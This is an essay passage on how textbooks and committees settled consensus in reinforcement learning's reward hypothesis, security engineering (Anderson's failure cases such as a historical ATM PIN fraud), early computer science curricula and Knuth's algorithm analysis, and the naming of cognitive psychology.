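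*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose that a robot passes two junctions and may turn left then right, or right then left, but must not turn the same way twice. If the reward depends only on the current junction and turn, making both permitted routes best makes the forbidden ones equally good. This example is easy to fix, however, by including the first turn in the state.

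Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles A and B, the goal ranks one above the other or ranks them equal.
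- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount rate.

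The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, and they neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis. Anyone who wants to reject it now has to say which axiom a reasonable goal can violate, or dispute the researchers' interpretation of "goals".

Independence is probably the easiest to break. Suppose a courier service wants to make as many deliveries as possible while expecting no more than one accident a week. Plan A brings 50 deliveries and one accident, and plan B brings 90 deliveries and two accidents, so the service prefers A. Now suppose a fair coin decides each week whether the service follows its chosen plan or stays at home. The service then expects 25 deliveries and half an accident with A, or 45 deliveries and one accident with B. Both are within the limit, so it prefers B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and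 conclude that goals with such constraints do not always meet their definition of a goal. A critic could answer that this counts against the definition, since safety limits are among engineers' most ordinary goals.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) group the reward hypothesis with the assumptions that research should concentrate on environments and that learning ends when the agent finds a solution. They would drop those two assumptions but only qualify the reward hypothesis, which they say does not really deserve the name "dogma". They worry that it requires complete preferences. A reward function forces a ranking between happiness and justice, but someone may have no such ranking, which is different from being indifferent between them.

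Abel and colleagues' complaint about environments applies most directly to the textbook's framework. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. The assumption about learning comes less from the textbook. As Abel and colleagues point out, Sutton and Barto wrote that an agent always tries to increase its reward but doesn't ever have to reach the maximum.

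*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) accepts the theorem but argues that living things break two of its axioms, completeness and independence. Evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers with no ranking between them, which the paper takes as a failure of completeness. But the lack of a ranking between species does not show that any one organism has incomplete preferences. The case against independence is stronger, because an animal has to keep its temperature and its risk of death within limits while it looks for food, and these limits work much like the courier's cap on accidents.

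Other recent work looks for replacements. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives axioms for lexicographic rewards, which rank objectives by priority, so that a lower one matters only when those above it are tied. This typically means giving up continuity. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics and logic to separate how an agent represents a goal from what the goal means.

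Newer teaching material has started to include the qualification. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) presents the hypothesis alongside the work of Bowling and colleagues, and notes that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Researchers can disagree about this and still use a single reward, because the convention only has to work for the problem at hand.

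## Collecting failure cases in security engineering

Security engineering is the design of systems that must keep working while somebody tries to make them fail. The field is organised by cases, meaning that its members share a collection of analysed failures rather than a theory. They know many of the same frauds and break-ins, and they judge a new design partly by asking whether it repeats one of them. Nobody has given the field a single problem and notation, as Sutton and Barto did for reinforcement learning.

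*Security Engineering*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, did more than any other textbook to teach security through collected cases of failure. Its three editions came out in 2001, 2008 and 2020. The many earlier security textbooks mostly started from models or mathematics.

### Ciphers and formal models, 1982 to 1994

Dorothy Denning's *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982) taught ciphers and then formal rules for who may read what. Morrie Gasser's *Building a Secure Computer System* (1988) explained how to build an operating system around a small trusted core that designers could check against a model. Charles Pfleeger's *Security in Computing* (1989) was broader and covered law and ethics, but it also put encryption near the front. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* (1994) was a programmer's guide to ciphers and the protocols that use them.

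Researchers agreed on some of this material. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) traces the basic design principles to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. In 1983 the US Department of Defense issued the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading secure computers, which heavily influenced research for the rest of the decade. Under the leading formal model, Bell-LaPadula, a program cleared for Secret could not read Top Secret files or write to Unclassified ones, which stopped secrets from flowing to lower classification levels.

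But by the time Gasser's book appeared, researchers were arguing about whether the model captured security at all. John McLean described an imaginary computer, System Z, that answers any request by reclassifying every file at the lowest level and then granting access. It follows the model's rules but protects nothing. Some researchers replied that the model was only a tool for exploring one possible definition of security, while others thought it captured what people ordinarily meant by the word. They also disagreed about whether mathematical proofs could make real programs trustworthy. So Gasser and Pfleeger wrote their books after the US government had settled on a method but before researchers had agreed that it worked.

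### Anderson's survey of cash machine fraud

The companies that made security equipment for banks were more united. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson (1993) reported that they reached a consensus during the 1980s on the threat model, which describes who would attack and how. They expected criminals to have the skills of a government codebreaking agency, and they expected the banks' programmers to be able to build secure systems from the parts the companies sold. Much of their expertise came from government, where secrecy mattered most, so they concentrated on keeping each customer's PIN secret.

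Anderson had an unusual chance to compare this picture with real frauds when hundreds of customers sued British banks in 1992 over "phantom withdrawals", which the banks insisted could not happen. The customers' side hired him as an expert, and he interviewed former bank employees and criminals and studied victims' statements. Most of the thefts he found needed little technical skill. A clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. A programming error at one small institution gave every customer the same PIN. One make of cash machine paid out ten banknotes whenever somebody typed a fourteen-digit test sequence, which a bank had printed in its branch manual.

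Anderson also described the sophisticated attacks that worried the equipment makers. Only two of his examples had led to losses, and he thought both could just as easily count as implementation failures. He concluded that the threat model was "completely wrong".

Anderson's evidence came largely from a lawsuit in which he worked for one side. British banks also often left customers to bear the loss, so the mix of frauds may have been different elsewhere. But he cited a survey of US defence organisations that supported his main finding, that poor implementation was the main security problem.

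Anderson blamed the mistake on a lack of feedback. Investigators examine every airliner crash, and flying instructors pass on the findings, but banks and governments kept their security failures secret. He cited Kuhn, called for a new paradigm and suggested borrowing one from safety engineering, as some AI safety textbooks now do. Safety engineers begin by listing every known way a system can fail. As far as he knew, nobody had tried this for commercial cryptography.

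### A PIN that opened every account

One of the frauds shows how a case can teach a general lesson. In the usual design, from IBM, a bank encrypted the account number with a secret key and derived the PIN from the result. Some banks instead chose PINs at random and had to store them. One large British bank encrypted each PIN and wrote the result on the card's magnetic strip.

Let E stand for encryption with the bank's secret key. The card for account A, with the PIN 4071, then carried

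A, E(4071).

To check a customer, the system encrypted the PIN the customer typed and compared the result with the value on the strip. If the two matched, the machine paid out from account A.

A thief who read the strip could not recover the PIN without the key, so the design did keep the PIN secret. But it also relied on an assumption that nothing enforced, namely that the account number and the encrypted PIN on a card belonged together. A thief with an account at the same bank could rewrite the strip on his own card as

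B, E(4071),

where B was somebody else's account. He then typed 4071, his own PIN, and the machine paid him from account B. He did not need to break the cipher or learn the victim's PIN.

Criminals took fifteen years to notice this. *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter in the 2020 edition of Anderson's textbook, recounts how a fraudster named Andrew Stone discovered it by chance when he put his wife's account number on his own card. Stone trained accomplices and wrote a manual in prison. Losses from this trick are hard to separate from losses from other frauds, but *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) reports that about 2,000 customers sought £2 million in refunds from thirteen banks. The banks got the case split into thousands of small claims, which the victims lacked the expertise to pursue.

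The remedy is to encrypt the account number and the PIN together, so that the card carries

A, E(A, 4071).

If a thief changes A to B, the system calculates E(B, 4071), which does not match. VISA was already recommending this in 1993, but not every bank did it.

The narrow lesson is to tie a secret to whatever it unlocks. Anderson, who had helped design such systems in the 1980s, also drew the broader lesson that he and his colleagues had worried about clever criminals when they should have worried about whether ordinary bank programmers could use their products correctly. So many people used cash machines that somebody was likely to stumble on even an obscure flaw.

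Students learn from a case like this much as they learn from one of Kuhn's exemplars, except that the original designers got the answer wrong. A student who understands the case can look for the same weakness in a train ticket or an office pass.

### Schneier's change of mind

*Applied Cryptography* came out at about the same time as Anderson's paper and reached many more people. Udell (2000) wrote in *Bruce Schneier's Secrets and Lies* that everyone who had to understand or implement cryptographic algorithms read *Applied Cryptography*. Schneier wrote in its second edition that "we need to protect ourselves with mathematics."

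He took this back in a later book, *Secrets and Lies*, written "partly to correct a mistake" (Schneier, 2000, preface). After years as a consultant, he had found that the weak points in security systems were in the hardware, software, networks and people, and had nothing to do with the mathematics. A colleague had told him that the world was full of bad security systems designed by people who had read *Applied Cryptography*.

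Schneier still thought that what he had described was true, but he regretted having written about cryptography with no context, which led readers to treat it as "magic security dust". His textbook had codified results that cryptographers agreed on while encouraging a mistaken view of which problems mattered. Schneier and Ferguson later wrote *Practical Cryptography* to give engineers the advice the earlier book lacked.

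The colleague's remark is only an anecdote, and *Applied Cryptography* cannot have started the mistake, because Anderson had already traced it to the military thinking of the 1970s. At most, the book spread it to a new generation of programmers.

### The textbook of 2001 and its later editions

Anderson and Schneier had thus reached much the same diagnosis before *Security Engineering* appeared. Schneier wrote the foreword and called it "the first, and only, end-to-end modern security design and engineering book". In the original preface, which appears alongside his *Preface to the Second Edition* (2008), Anderson described security engineering as a discipline only "starting to emerge". He thought engineers understood the underlying technologies fairly well, but that few knew how to apply them.

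Anderson wanted working programmers to learn from failures outside their own industry. The designers of an anti-aircraft radar, for example, did not know about a simple attack on the type of cipher they used, so the radar was easy to jam. A trick that radar engineers knew well defeated most digital watermarks, the hidden marks that publishers use to trace copies. He presented the book partly as original research, an attempt to find the principles that such cases had in common.

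So when Anderson's book appeared, there was considerable agreement on the component technologies but little on the field's boundary. Wiley, the publisher, says in its description of the third edition that the book "helped establish the discipline", but it has an interest in promoting the book. Groce, a software engineering researcher who reviewed the second edition, is a better source. He finds it far from obvious what security engineering covers, and credits Anderson with answering the question.

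The view that most failures lie outside the mathematics would have spread without the textbook, since Schneier had published it the year before. The collection of cases depended more on Anderson himself, who drew on his courses at Cambridge, his research and his consulting. Few other people had seen so many failures first-hand.

In the 2001 edition of Anderson's *Security Engineering*, the chapters on basic concepts covered protocols, passwords, access control, cryptography and distributed systems. By 2008, criminals had specialised and were working for profit, and Anderson wrote that security engineers also needed to understand economics and human factors. In the third edition, the second chapter is about who the opponent is, the third covers psychology and usability, and a separate chapter covers economics.

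The biggest reversal was in the kind of system Gasser had taught people to build. Anderson's *Preface to the Third Edition* reported that, after forty years and billions of dollars of government funding, the Pentagon had abandoned as unworkable its policy of requiring computers that stop information flowing downwards. Engineers now assumed that every system had bugs, and put more effort into detecting attacks, fixing the bugs and recovering. Anderson kept and updated the chapters on banking, nuclear command and security printing. He thought the basic questions had stayed the same: what are we trying to prevent, and will the proposed mechanisms work?

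### Writing down the consensus in 2019

The Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), an official attempt to record what the field agrees on, appeared in 2019, 18 years after Anderson's first edition and 37 years after Denning's book. British academics began this free reference work in 2017, and the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, owns the copyright. *Introduction to CyBOK* (Martin, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version, which had nineteen "knowledge areas" and more than 800 pages, according to Tripwire (2020), a security company.

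To decide what belonged in it, Rashid, Danezis and colleagues (2019), in *Scope for the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge*, used workshops, interviews, an online survey and computer analysis of a large body of text. Participants in the workshops sorted topics as if they were shopping. They put topics to include in the trolley, left those that needed more discussion on the shelf and threw those outside the field in the bin. This is good evidence about the boundary, because it doesn't depend on any one textbook. If we take 2019 as the date of agreement on the boundary, then

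lag on the boundary = 2001 − 2019 = −18 years.

The true gap may be shorter, since people could have agreed before anyone asked them. The organisers called the field "cyber security", so Anderson's name for it did not become the official one.

There was less agreement about the content. In 2017 Herley and van Oorschot found no consensus on what a science of security should look like, although they did find agreement that security research was still in its early days. In *Scoping the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge*, Rashid, Danezis and colleagues called the field's foundational knowledge "fragmented" compared with that of physics or biology. According to the project's own description, reproduced in UNSW's *External resources*, researchers, teachers and practitioners had not agreed on what that knowledge was. Rashid nevertheless said the project aimed to codify "generally recognised knowledge"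 and leave out topics that were still emerging. CyBOK was therefore partly an attempt to create the consensus it was supposed to record. Rashid (2024) reported in *Foundations and Resources for the Community* that more than 115 experts had taken part and that anyone could propose changes.

### Whether cases add up to principles

A large collection of failures may still not amount to general knowledge. Herley and van Oorschot point out that a new attack shows something is possible but often doesn't test any hypothesis. They also want evidence for anything security experts call a principle, however sensible it sounds.

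In 1979 Robert Morris and Ken Thompson published *Password Security: A Case History*. They had observed that people chose ordinary English words as passwords, and they recommended adding capitals, digits and special characters. This advice became part of an American government standard, but for three decades hardly anyone checked whether it worked. When researchers did, they found that the rules did not have the predicted effect.

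The case was sound, since people really did choose bad passwords. But the remedy was a guess about how they would respond to a new rule, and the case contained no evidence about that. By contrast, anyone could confirm the remedy for the PIN fraud by working through the design. Cases can therefore support principles about how systems fit together, but principles about what people will do also need measurements.

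Anderson answered in 1993 that aviation learns from its failures and has become very safe, with a risk of death of about one in a million per journey. Doctors also learn from individual cases, and Herley and van Oorschot themselves compare the scientific method to how doctors diagnose by ruling out possibilities. But aviation has compulsory investigations and reliable counts of flights, and medicine has controlled trials. The comparison is a good argument for studying failures but a weaker one for relying on a textbook to spread the lessons.

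The 2020 chapter reports that bank card fraud has grown in value but fallen as a share of transactions, which suggests that the industry has learned something. But Anderson described the fourteen-digit test sequence in 1993 and again in the 2001 textbook, and similar incidents were still occurring in 2007. An aviation regulator can ground an airline that ignores a crash investigation's findings, while a bank could ignore Anderson's book and, in Britain, often leave its customers to pay for the fraud.

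## Setting the boundaries of early computer science

In security engineering, a committee set the field's boundaries 18 years after Anderson's textbook. Computer science, by contrast, had departments, a name and an official curriculum before it had most of the textbooks its courses needed. Setting boundaries means deciding what counts as the subject, and therefore which topics a department teaches. This can happen while a field's methods and theory are still limited. Universities often force the decision because a new department has to advertise a degree and hire people to teach it.

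### A programming textbook for one machine, 1951

The first programming textbook predates the field of computer science by more than a decade. Maurice Wilkes, David Wheeler and Stanley Gill published *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer* in 1951. They worked with EDSAC, a computer that had run at Cambridge since 1949. They taught readers to build programs from a library of subroutines, which are short, tested pieces of program for jobs such as taking a square root.

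University teaching about computers was older still. NYU's *Early Education* describes lectures by computer designers at the University of Pennsylvania in 1946, within electrical engineering. Nobody yet called any of this computer science. If we take 1968, when an official curriculum adopted that name, as the date of agreement, then

lag on the name = 1951 − 1968 = −17 years.

The book taught a method to people who had a machine to use. It did not propose a name or describe a field, so it cannot have created that agreement.

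### Departments and the defence of a name, 1962 to 1967

Purdue University formed the first computer science department in 1962, and Stanford followed in 1965. A department is fairly good evidence of a field, since a university has to pay for it and accept that the mathematics or electrical engineering department cannot cover the subject. But it mostly shows that founders and administrators agreed. George Forsythe, who had founded Stanford's department, asserted in a Communications of the ACM article on its programme that a North American university could meet the aims of computer science education only through a separate department.

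The spread of degree programmes is stronger evidence about the name. A volume reprinting ACM's early curricula (ACM, 1983) includes figures from a national survey. In 1964–65 the United States had 12 doctoral programmes called computer science, and universities expected to have 38 by 1968–69. They expected the number of doctoral programmes classed only as "similar" to grow from 21 to 28. Some of the expected programmes may never have opened, but universities had begun to prefer the name "computer science".

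Not everyone accepted the name. *Computer Science* (1967) was a letter to *Science* from Newell, Perlis and Simon, who all taught at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, to colleagues who kept asking whether there was such a thing. They argued that wherever there are phenomena, there can be a science to explain them. Computers produce phenomena, so they defined computer science as the study of computers, just as botany is the study of plants.

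Most of the letter deals with objections. One was that computers are artificial and so obey no fixed laws. Newell and colleagues replied that this would also rule out the physics of superconductors and the study of hybrid corn. Another was that a computer is an instrument, like a thermometer, and there is no science of thermometers. They answered that studying thermometers leads to other sciences, while studying computers leads to more study of computers. A third was that the real subject was algorithms (step-by-step procedures for solving problems). They replied that by "computers" they meant the hardware, the programs and everything that goes with them.

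This is a good defence of the name, but it does very little to set a boundary, so anyone planning a degree still had to decide what to include. Newell and colleagues did not intend to set one. They wrote that phenomena "define the focus of a science, not its boundaries", and left the division between science and engineering to be settled over time.

### What Curriculum 68 required and left out

ACM's curriculum committee published preliminary recommendations in 1965 and a full version, Curriculum 68, in March 1968. The committee noticed that over those three years there had come to be less debate about whether the discipline existed and more about what to call it and what it should include. Some people wanted to call it "information science". The committee cited the 1967 letter, chose "computer science" and conceded that others might use another name for essentially the same thing.

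It described 22 courses. Every student had to take eight of them:

- introduction to computing
- computers and programming
- discrete structures, the mathematics of separate objects such as sets, logical statements and networks
- numerical calculus
- data structures, the ways of arranging information in a computer's memory
- programming languages
- computer organisation
- systems programming

Students also chose two of five other courses, which covered compilers, switching circuits, abstract machines and numerical analysis. They needed at least 18 semester hours of mathematics as well, including calculus, linear algebra and probability.

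The committee also made clear what it left out. It left the training of computer operators and coders to vocational schools, and expected most business programmers to keep taking degrees in the subjects where they applied computers. It thought departments of philosophy and sociology should take the lead on the social effects of computing. It considered programming skill an important by-product of the degree, but "by no means the main purpose".

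All this happened before suitable textbooks existed. The committee warned that new programmes would struggle to find qualified teachers and that there were "few textbooks". In 1973 another ACM group published a plan of four courses for small colleges and reported that no available text suited the course on how hardware and software fit together. The course outlines therefore served as guides for textbook authors. A textbook published after 1968 for one of these courses could codify the boundary that the committee had already set.

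Gupta (2004), in *Computer Science Curriculum Developments in the USA in the 1960s*, concludes that Curriculum 68 was very influential and apparently widely used. Illinois Tech's *The 1960s* describes, as one example, a department that opened in 1971 with courses that followed the guidelines. The best figures come from Gerald Engel's survey of 26 institutions that granted doctorates in the field in 1971. According to *The ACM and IEEE-CS Guidelines For Undergraduate CS Education*, a history of the curricula, between 22 and 25 of them offered each of the eight required courses or a close equivalent. Only 14 had undergraduate programmes, and these matched the curriculum less well.

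Many of those courses probably existed before 1968, in which case the committee only codified them. Discrete structures is a better test of whether the committee created agreement. The 1965 recommendations did not require a course like it, and three years after the committee added one, nearly all the departments in Engel's survey could offer their students something similar. But some of them relied on an existing course in the mathematics department, so the committee may have created less agreement than it appears from the survey.

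### Employers' objections and Curriculum 78

People who worked in business computing thought the committee had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. The trade magazine *Datamation* wrote in 1968 that excluding the business student seemed "somewhat arbitrary". Raymond Wishner of American University complained in a letter to ACM that the courses suited physical scientists and engineers. He wanted six hours of case studies of working computer systems, and warned that computer science departments would, like economics departments, train theorists who knew little about how firms operate. John Maniotes, who ran a two-year programme in computer technology, had met recent master's graduates who could not apply their theory to industry's problems. He had his own graduates to promote, but others made the same complaint.

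The historian Nathan Ensmenger treats this as a contest between groups with different needs. According to a 2013 review of his book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, academics wanted an intellectual foundation for programming, employers wanted educational standards, and computing workers wanted professional ones. The academics wrote the curriculum, and their emphasis on theory makes sense because they had to convince universities that computing was a discipline. A dean would take a degree based on theorems more seriously than one in payroll processing.

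ACM answered the objection partly through a separate committee, which published a curriculum in information systems in 1972 for people who would use computers to run organisations. Curriculum 78 later listed, as its first aim for students, that they be able to write programs in a reasonable time that work and that other people can read.

| | Curriculum 68 | Curriculum 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing courses | Eight required, two from a list | Eight required, four electives |
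| Mathematics | At least 18 hours | At least 15 hours |
| Discrete structures | Required computing course | Required mathematics course |
| Numerical methods | Required | Elective |
| File processing | An application area | Required |
| Computers and society | Left to other departments | Strongly recommended elective |

Mathematics was cut by only three hours, but the course prerequisites changed much more. In 1968 a student had to pass discrete structures before starting data structures, programming languages or computer organisation. In 1978 only one advanced elective, on the theory of computation, required it. A student could now complete all eight core computing courses without using any university mathematics.

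The argument continued. Anthony Ralston and Mary Shaw criticised the lack of connection and called for two years of discrete mathematics alongside the core. In 1986, a group of liberal-arts teachers wrote that Curriculum 78 had failed to explain the principles of the discipline. The 2001 curriculum put discrete structures back into the core, although an earlier survey of about 150 departments had found that many still taught the 1978 courses.

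### Knuth's standard of proof

Researchers could not learn from a list of courses how to show that one program was better than another. Programmers in the 1960s often compared programs by timing them, so the result depended on the machine, the data and how carefully each program had been written. Donald Knuth offered a stricter standard in *Fundamental Algorithms*, the first volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*, which also came out in 1968. He set out an algorithm as numbered steps and proved that it stops with the right answer. Then he worked out the minimum, maximum and average number of times each step runs. He named this the analysis of algorithms.

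One of his early examples is finding the largest of n numbers. The procedure starts with the first number as the maximum, compares the current maximum with each remaining number in turn, and replaces it whenever a larger one turns up. This always takes n − 1 comparisons, but the number of times the maximum changes varies from none, if the largest number comes first, to n − 1, if the numbers are in rising order.

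To find the average, suppose that the numbers are all different and that every order is equally likely. The k-th number becomes the new maximum only if it is the largest of the first k. Each of those k numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 1/k. Adding these probabilities for every number after the first gives

average changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n = H(n) − 1,

where H(n), the n-th harmonic number, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

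With three numbers it is easy to check this by hand. The six possible orders produce 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 changes, an average of 5/6, which is 1/2 + 1/3. For ten numbers,

H(10) − 1 ≈ 2.93 − 1 = 1.93.

The average grows very slowly, to only about 13 changes for a million numbers.

Knuth then turned the count into a running time. He wrote the procedure for MIX, an imaginary computer on which every instruction takes a fixed number of time units, and found that it needs 5 + 5n + 3A units for n numbers, where A is the number of changes. Ten numbers therefore take about 61 units on average and 82 at worst. Anyone can check the calculation, and it remains valid when real computers become obsolete. The average assumes that the numbers are in random order, so it is the wrong one to use for a program whose data usually arrive nearly sorted, although the proof is still correct.

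This is an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. Students who follow it learn to look for the quantity that varies, find the probability of each change and add them up, and can then try the same thing on a sorting method. The approach did reach the curriculum. The catalogue description of the 1968 data structures course covers sorting without mentioning its cost, while the corresponding required course of 1978 was called "Data Structures and Algorithm Analysis" and spent 30 percent of its time on designing and analysing efficient algorithms. So

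lag on methods = 1968 − 1978 = −10 years at most.

Others besides Knuth were influential in those ten years. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had published a theory in 1965 that classified problems by the time needed to solve them, and a 1974 textbook by Alfred Aho, John Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman taught students to compare how fast running times grow without counting every step. Some kind of analysis would have become standard without Knuth, but it would probably have paid less attention to averages and exact counts.

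### Seven planned volumes

Knuth began *The Art of Computer Programming* in 1962 as a single book of twelve chapters, after a publisher asked him to write about compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. It grew into a plan for seven volumes:

| Volume | Subject | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fundamental algorithms | 1968 |
| 2 | Seminumerical algorithms | 1969 |
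| 3 | Sorting and searching | 1973 |
| 4A, 4B | Combinatorial algorithms | 2011, 2022 |
| 5 | Syntactic algorithms | Not yet |
| 6 | Context-free languages | Not yet |
| 7 | Compilers | Not yet |

Wikipedia's *The Art of Computer Programming* lists no further volumes as of 2026, and Knuth plans to write more parts of Volume 4 before Volume 5. A reader in the online discussion *The Art of Computer Programming by Donald E. Knuth* quotes him as saying that he will write the last two volumes only if what he has to say is still relevant and nobody else has said it. He may therefore never write the volume on compilers, the subject he started with.

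A department can't wait decades for a textbook, and Knuth's series wasn't arranged to fit a degree. Researchers cite it for particular results, but a course textbook has to suit one level of student and fit into a term. The 1973 plan for small colleges listed Knuth's first and third volumes among sixteen sources for a course on data structures, and said that any text a teacher chose would need supplementing.

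The distinction isn't absolute, because Knuth wrote for learners too. Slashdot's *81-Year-Old Donald Knuth Releases New TAOCP Book* reports that one 2019 instalment had more than 650 exercises with answers, "designed for self-study". But Knuth's web page, *The Art of Computer Programming (TAOCP)*, records that *American Scientist* grouped the series with research works in 1999, naming it among the century's twelve best physical-science monographs, beside Einstein on relativity and Dirac on quantum mechanics. The series counts as a field-defining textbook mainly because the people who wrote and taught the shorter books had learned from it.

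### Agreement by committee, by one author and not at all

Committees and departments settled the field's name and most of its boundary. Тhe 1968 and 1978 curricula both include programming, data structures, programming languages and computer organisation in the core. The field's limits kept changing, however. In the 1968 curriculum, artificial intelligence was one of ten areas of method and application and had a single advanced course. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence is now one of the three bodies behind *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), along with ACM and IEEE-CS.

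Knuth did more than any committee to settle how to prove claims about an algorithm's efficiency. A committee can require a course on the subject, but someone first has to show that such proofs are possible and worthwhile. Knuth had less influence on which problems the field studied. He preferred to define computer science as the study of algorithms, but few departments have confined themselves to that subject. Newell and colleagues had listed the same view as an objection.

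Researchers never agreed on what kind of discipline computer science is. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, reprinted in University at Buffalo's *Required Readings for CSE/PHI 4/584* (2007), Newell and Simon observed that the nine earlier lecturers had presented nine different views of the field. They added a tenth, that it is an empirical science in which every new program is an experiment. Matti Tedre, a historian of computing, has traced the long rivalry between this view and the views that the field is a branch of mathematics or of engineering. In National Research Council's *Personal Statements of Passion About Computer Science Research* (2004), Gerald Sussman of MIT writes that computer science "is not a science" and has little to do with computers. Fifty years after the letter to *Science*, Rapaport was still comparing definitions in *What Is Computer Science?* (2017). He settled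 on a family of topics around the question of what can be computed, and how.

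## Naming cognitive psychology, 1967

Cognitive psychology owes its name mostly to a textbook, Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), whereas departments and a committee settled the name of computer science. Researchers can adopt a name without changing their experiments or accepting one another's methods or results, and psychologists spent more than a decade after the book appeared disagreeing about what else they shared.

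Cognitive psychology studies perception, attention, memory, language and thinking as ways of handling information. In the United States it developed alongside behaviourism, the view that psychology should study observable behaviour and not rely on people's reports about their own minds.

### Cognitive research before Neisser's book

*Perception and Communication* (1958), by the British psychologist Donald Broadbent, presented a flow diagram of attention and short-term memory in which a filter limits how much information gets through. *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, compared the plans that guide people's actions to computer programs. That year, seven years before Neisser's book, Miller and Jerome Bruner founded Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies.

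Other psychologists had also begun to treat these researchers as a group. Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues (2023), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology*, examined 332,498 articles that English-language psychology journals published between 1946 and 1990. They clustered authors who were cited together in these articles. The clusters show how psychologists at large grouped their colleagues, whatever those colleagues called themselves.

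In 1956–60 the future cognitive psychologists were still in the behaviourist cluster, though Miller, Bruner and Broadbent already formed a group inside it. By 1961–65 they had a cluster of their own in all but the smallest network. This gives

lag on the boundary = 1967 − 1965 = +2 years at least.

The true lag is probably longer, because citations trail research by a few years.

### Following information inward from the senses

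Neisser defined cognition as all the processes by which "the sensory input is transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered, and used". The book roughly follows the same order, from information arriving at the senses, through a series of transformations, to its use in memory and thought.

An experiment that George Sperling published in 1960 shows how this order connects separate topics. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People who tried to report all twelve could name only four or five. He then played a tone just after the letters had vanished, to tell people which row to report. They could now name about three of the four letters in whichever row he chose, so the number available to them must have been about

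3/4 × 12 = 9.

The image outlasts the flash, but it fades before anyone can name all the letters. This result involves a very brief memory, attention to one row, and language, since people have to turn shapes into names before the image goes, though a specialist in vision could treat it as a result about perception. Right after his introduction, Neisser discussed this kind of storage in a chapter that also covered how people put what they see into words.

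Ira Hyman, Neisser's former graduate student, recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology* that researchers throughout the field saw a unified theory that connected to their own work. Neisser's order of topics has also lasted. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, describes modern textbooks as moving from sensation and perception through memory to language and thinking. Neisser may deserve some credit for this order, since an author could just as well start with reasoning, but psychology textbooks often began with the senses long before him.

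### Giving readers a name for what they already did

Neisser did not think he had changed many minds. In a 1997 interview, published as *Interview with Ulric Neisser* (Szokolszky, 2013), he said the book was influential because he "was saying a lot of things that people were wanting to hear". Readers wrote to say they were glad he had named what they were already doing, and he compared them to the man who discovers that he has been speaking prose all his life.

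This is a thirty-year-old memory, but it fits the citation evidence, and the memory researcher Alan Baddeley also said that the book "named the field". A journal called *Cognitive Psychology* began publication in 1970. If we take that as the date of agreement, then

lag on the name = 1967 − 1970 = −3 years.

Although a gap this small could be noise, the book probably created agreement on the name. The journal has the same title, and psychologists could as easily have settled on "information-processing psychology", which many also used.

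There is less sign that Neisser's book changed the research. The cognitive cluster already received 13 to 18 percent of citations in 1961–65, depending on how many authors Engelen and colleagues included, and 16 to 26 percent ten years later. In 1971–75 Neisser was only the ninth most-cited author in the cluster, with 661 citations to all his work, compared with 1,856 for Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops. Neisser was no longer in the top ten by 1976–80. But these figures cannot measure how many students learned from the book.

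### Newell's complaint that experiments did not add up

Allen Newell, who had co-signed the 1967 letter defending computer science, was among the first to ask whether cognitive psychologists were making progress. His symposium commentary, *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972), listed 59 phenomena psychologists were investigating and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or all at once. He admired the experiments but could not convince himself that, even after thirty more years, their results would combine into a coherent understanding of the mind.

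One of his examples came from Broadbent. When people hear three items in the left ear and three others in the right at the same time, they find it easier to report one ear and then the other than to report the items in pairs. The original explanation was that switching between ears takes time. Hundreds of papers followed. While Newell was preparing his comments, *Science* published another explanation, that items simply fade and the order of reporting determines how long each one fades before it is reported. Newell was confident that this would not settle the matter either.

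He thought part of the trouble was that people can do the same task by different methods, and that averaging over them produces false regularities. Suppose that ten people each learn a word in a single jump, one on the first trial, another on the second and so on. After trial t, the share who know the word is

t/10.

The average rises smoothly by ten percentage points per trial, although nobody learned gradually. One of Newell's 24 questions was whether learning is gradual or all-or-none, and a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that it is gradual.

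Newell suggested three remedies, each of which would force separate results to fit together. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform a whole task, study one complex activity such as chess in full, or write a single program that performs many small experimental tasks.

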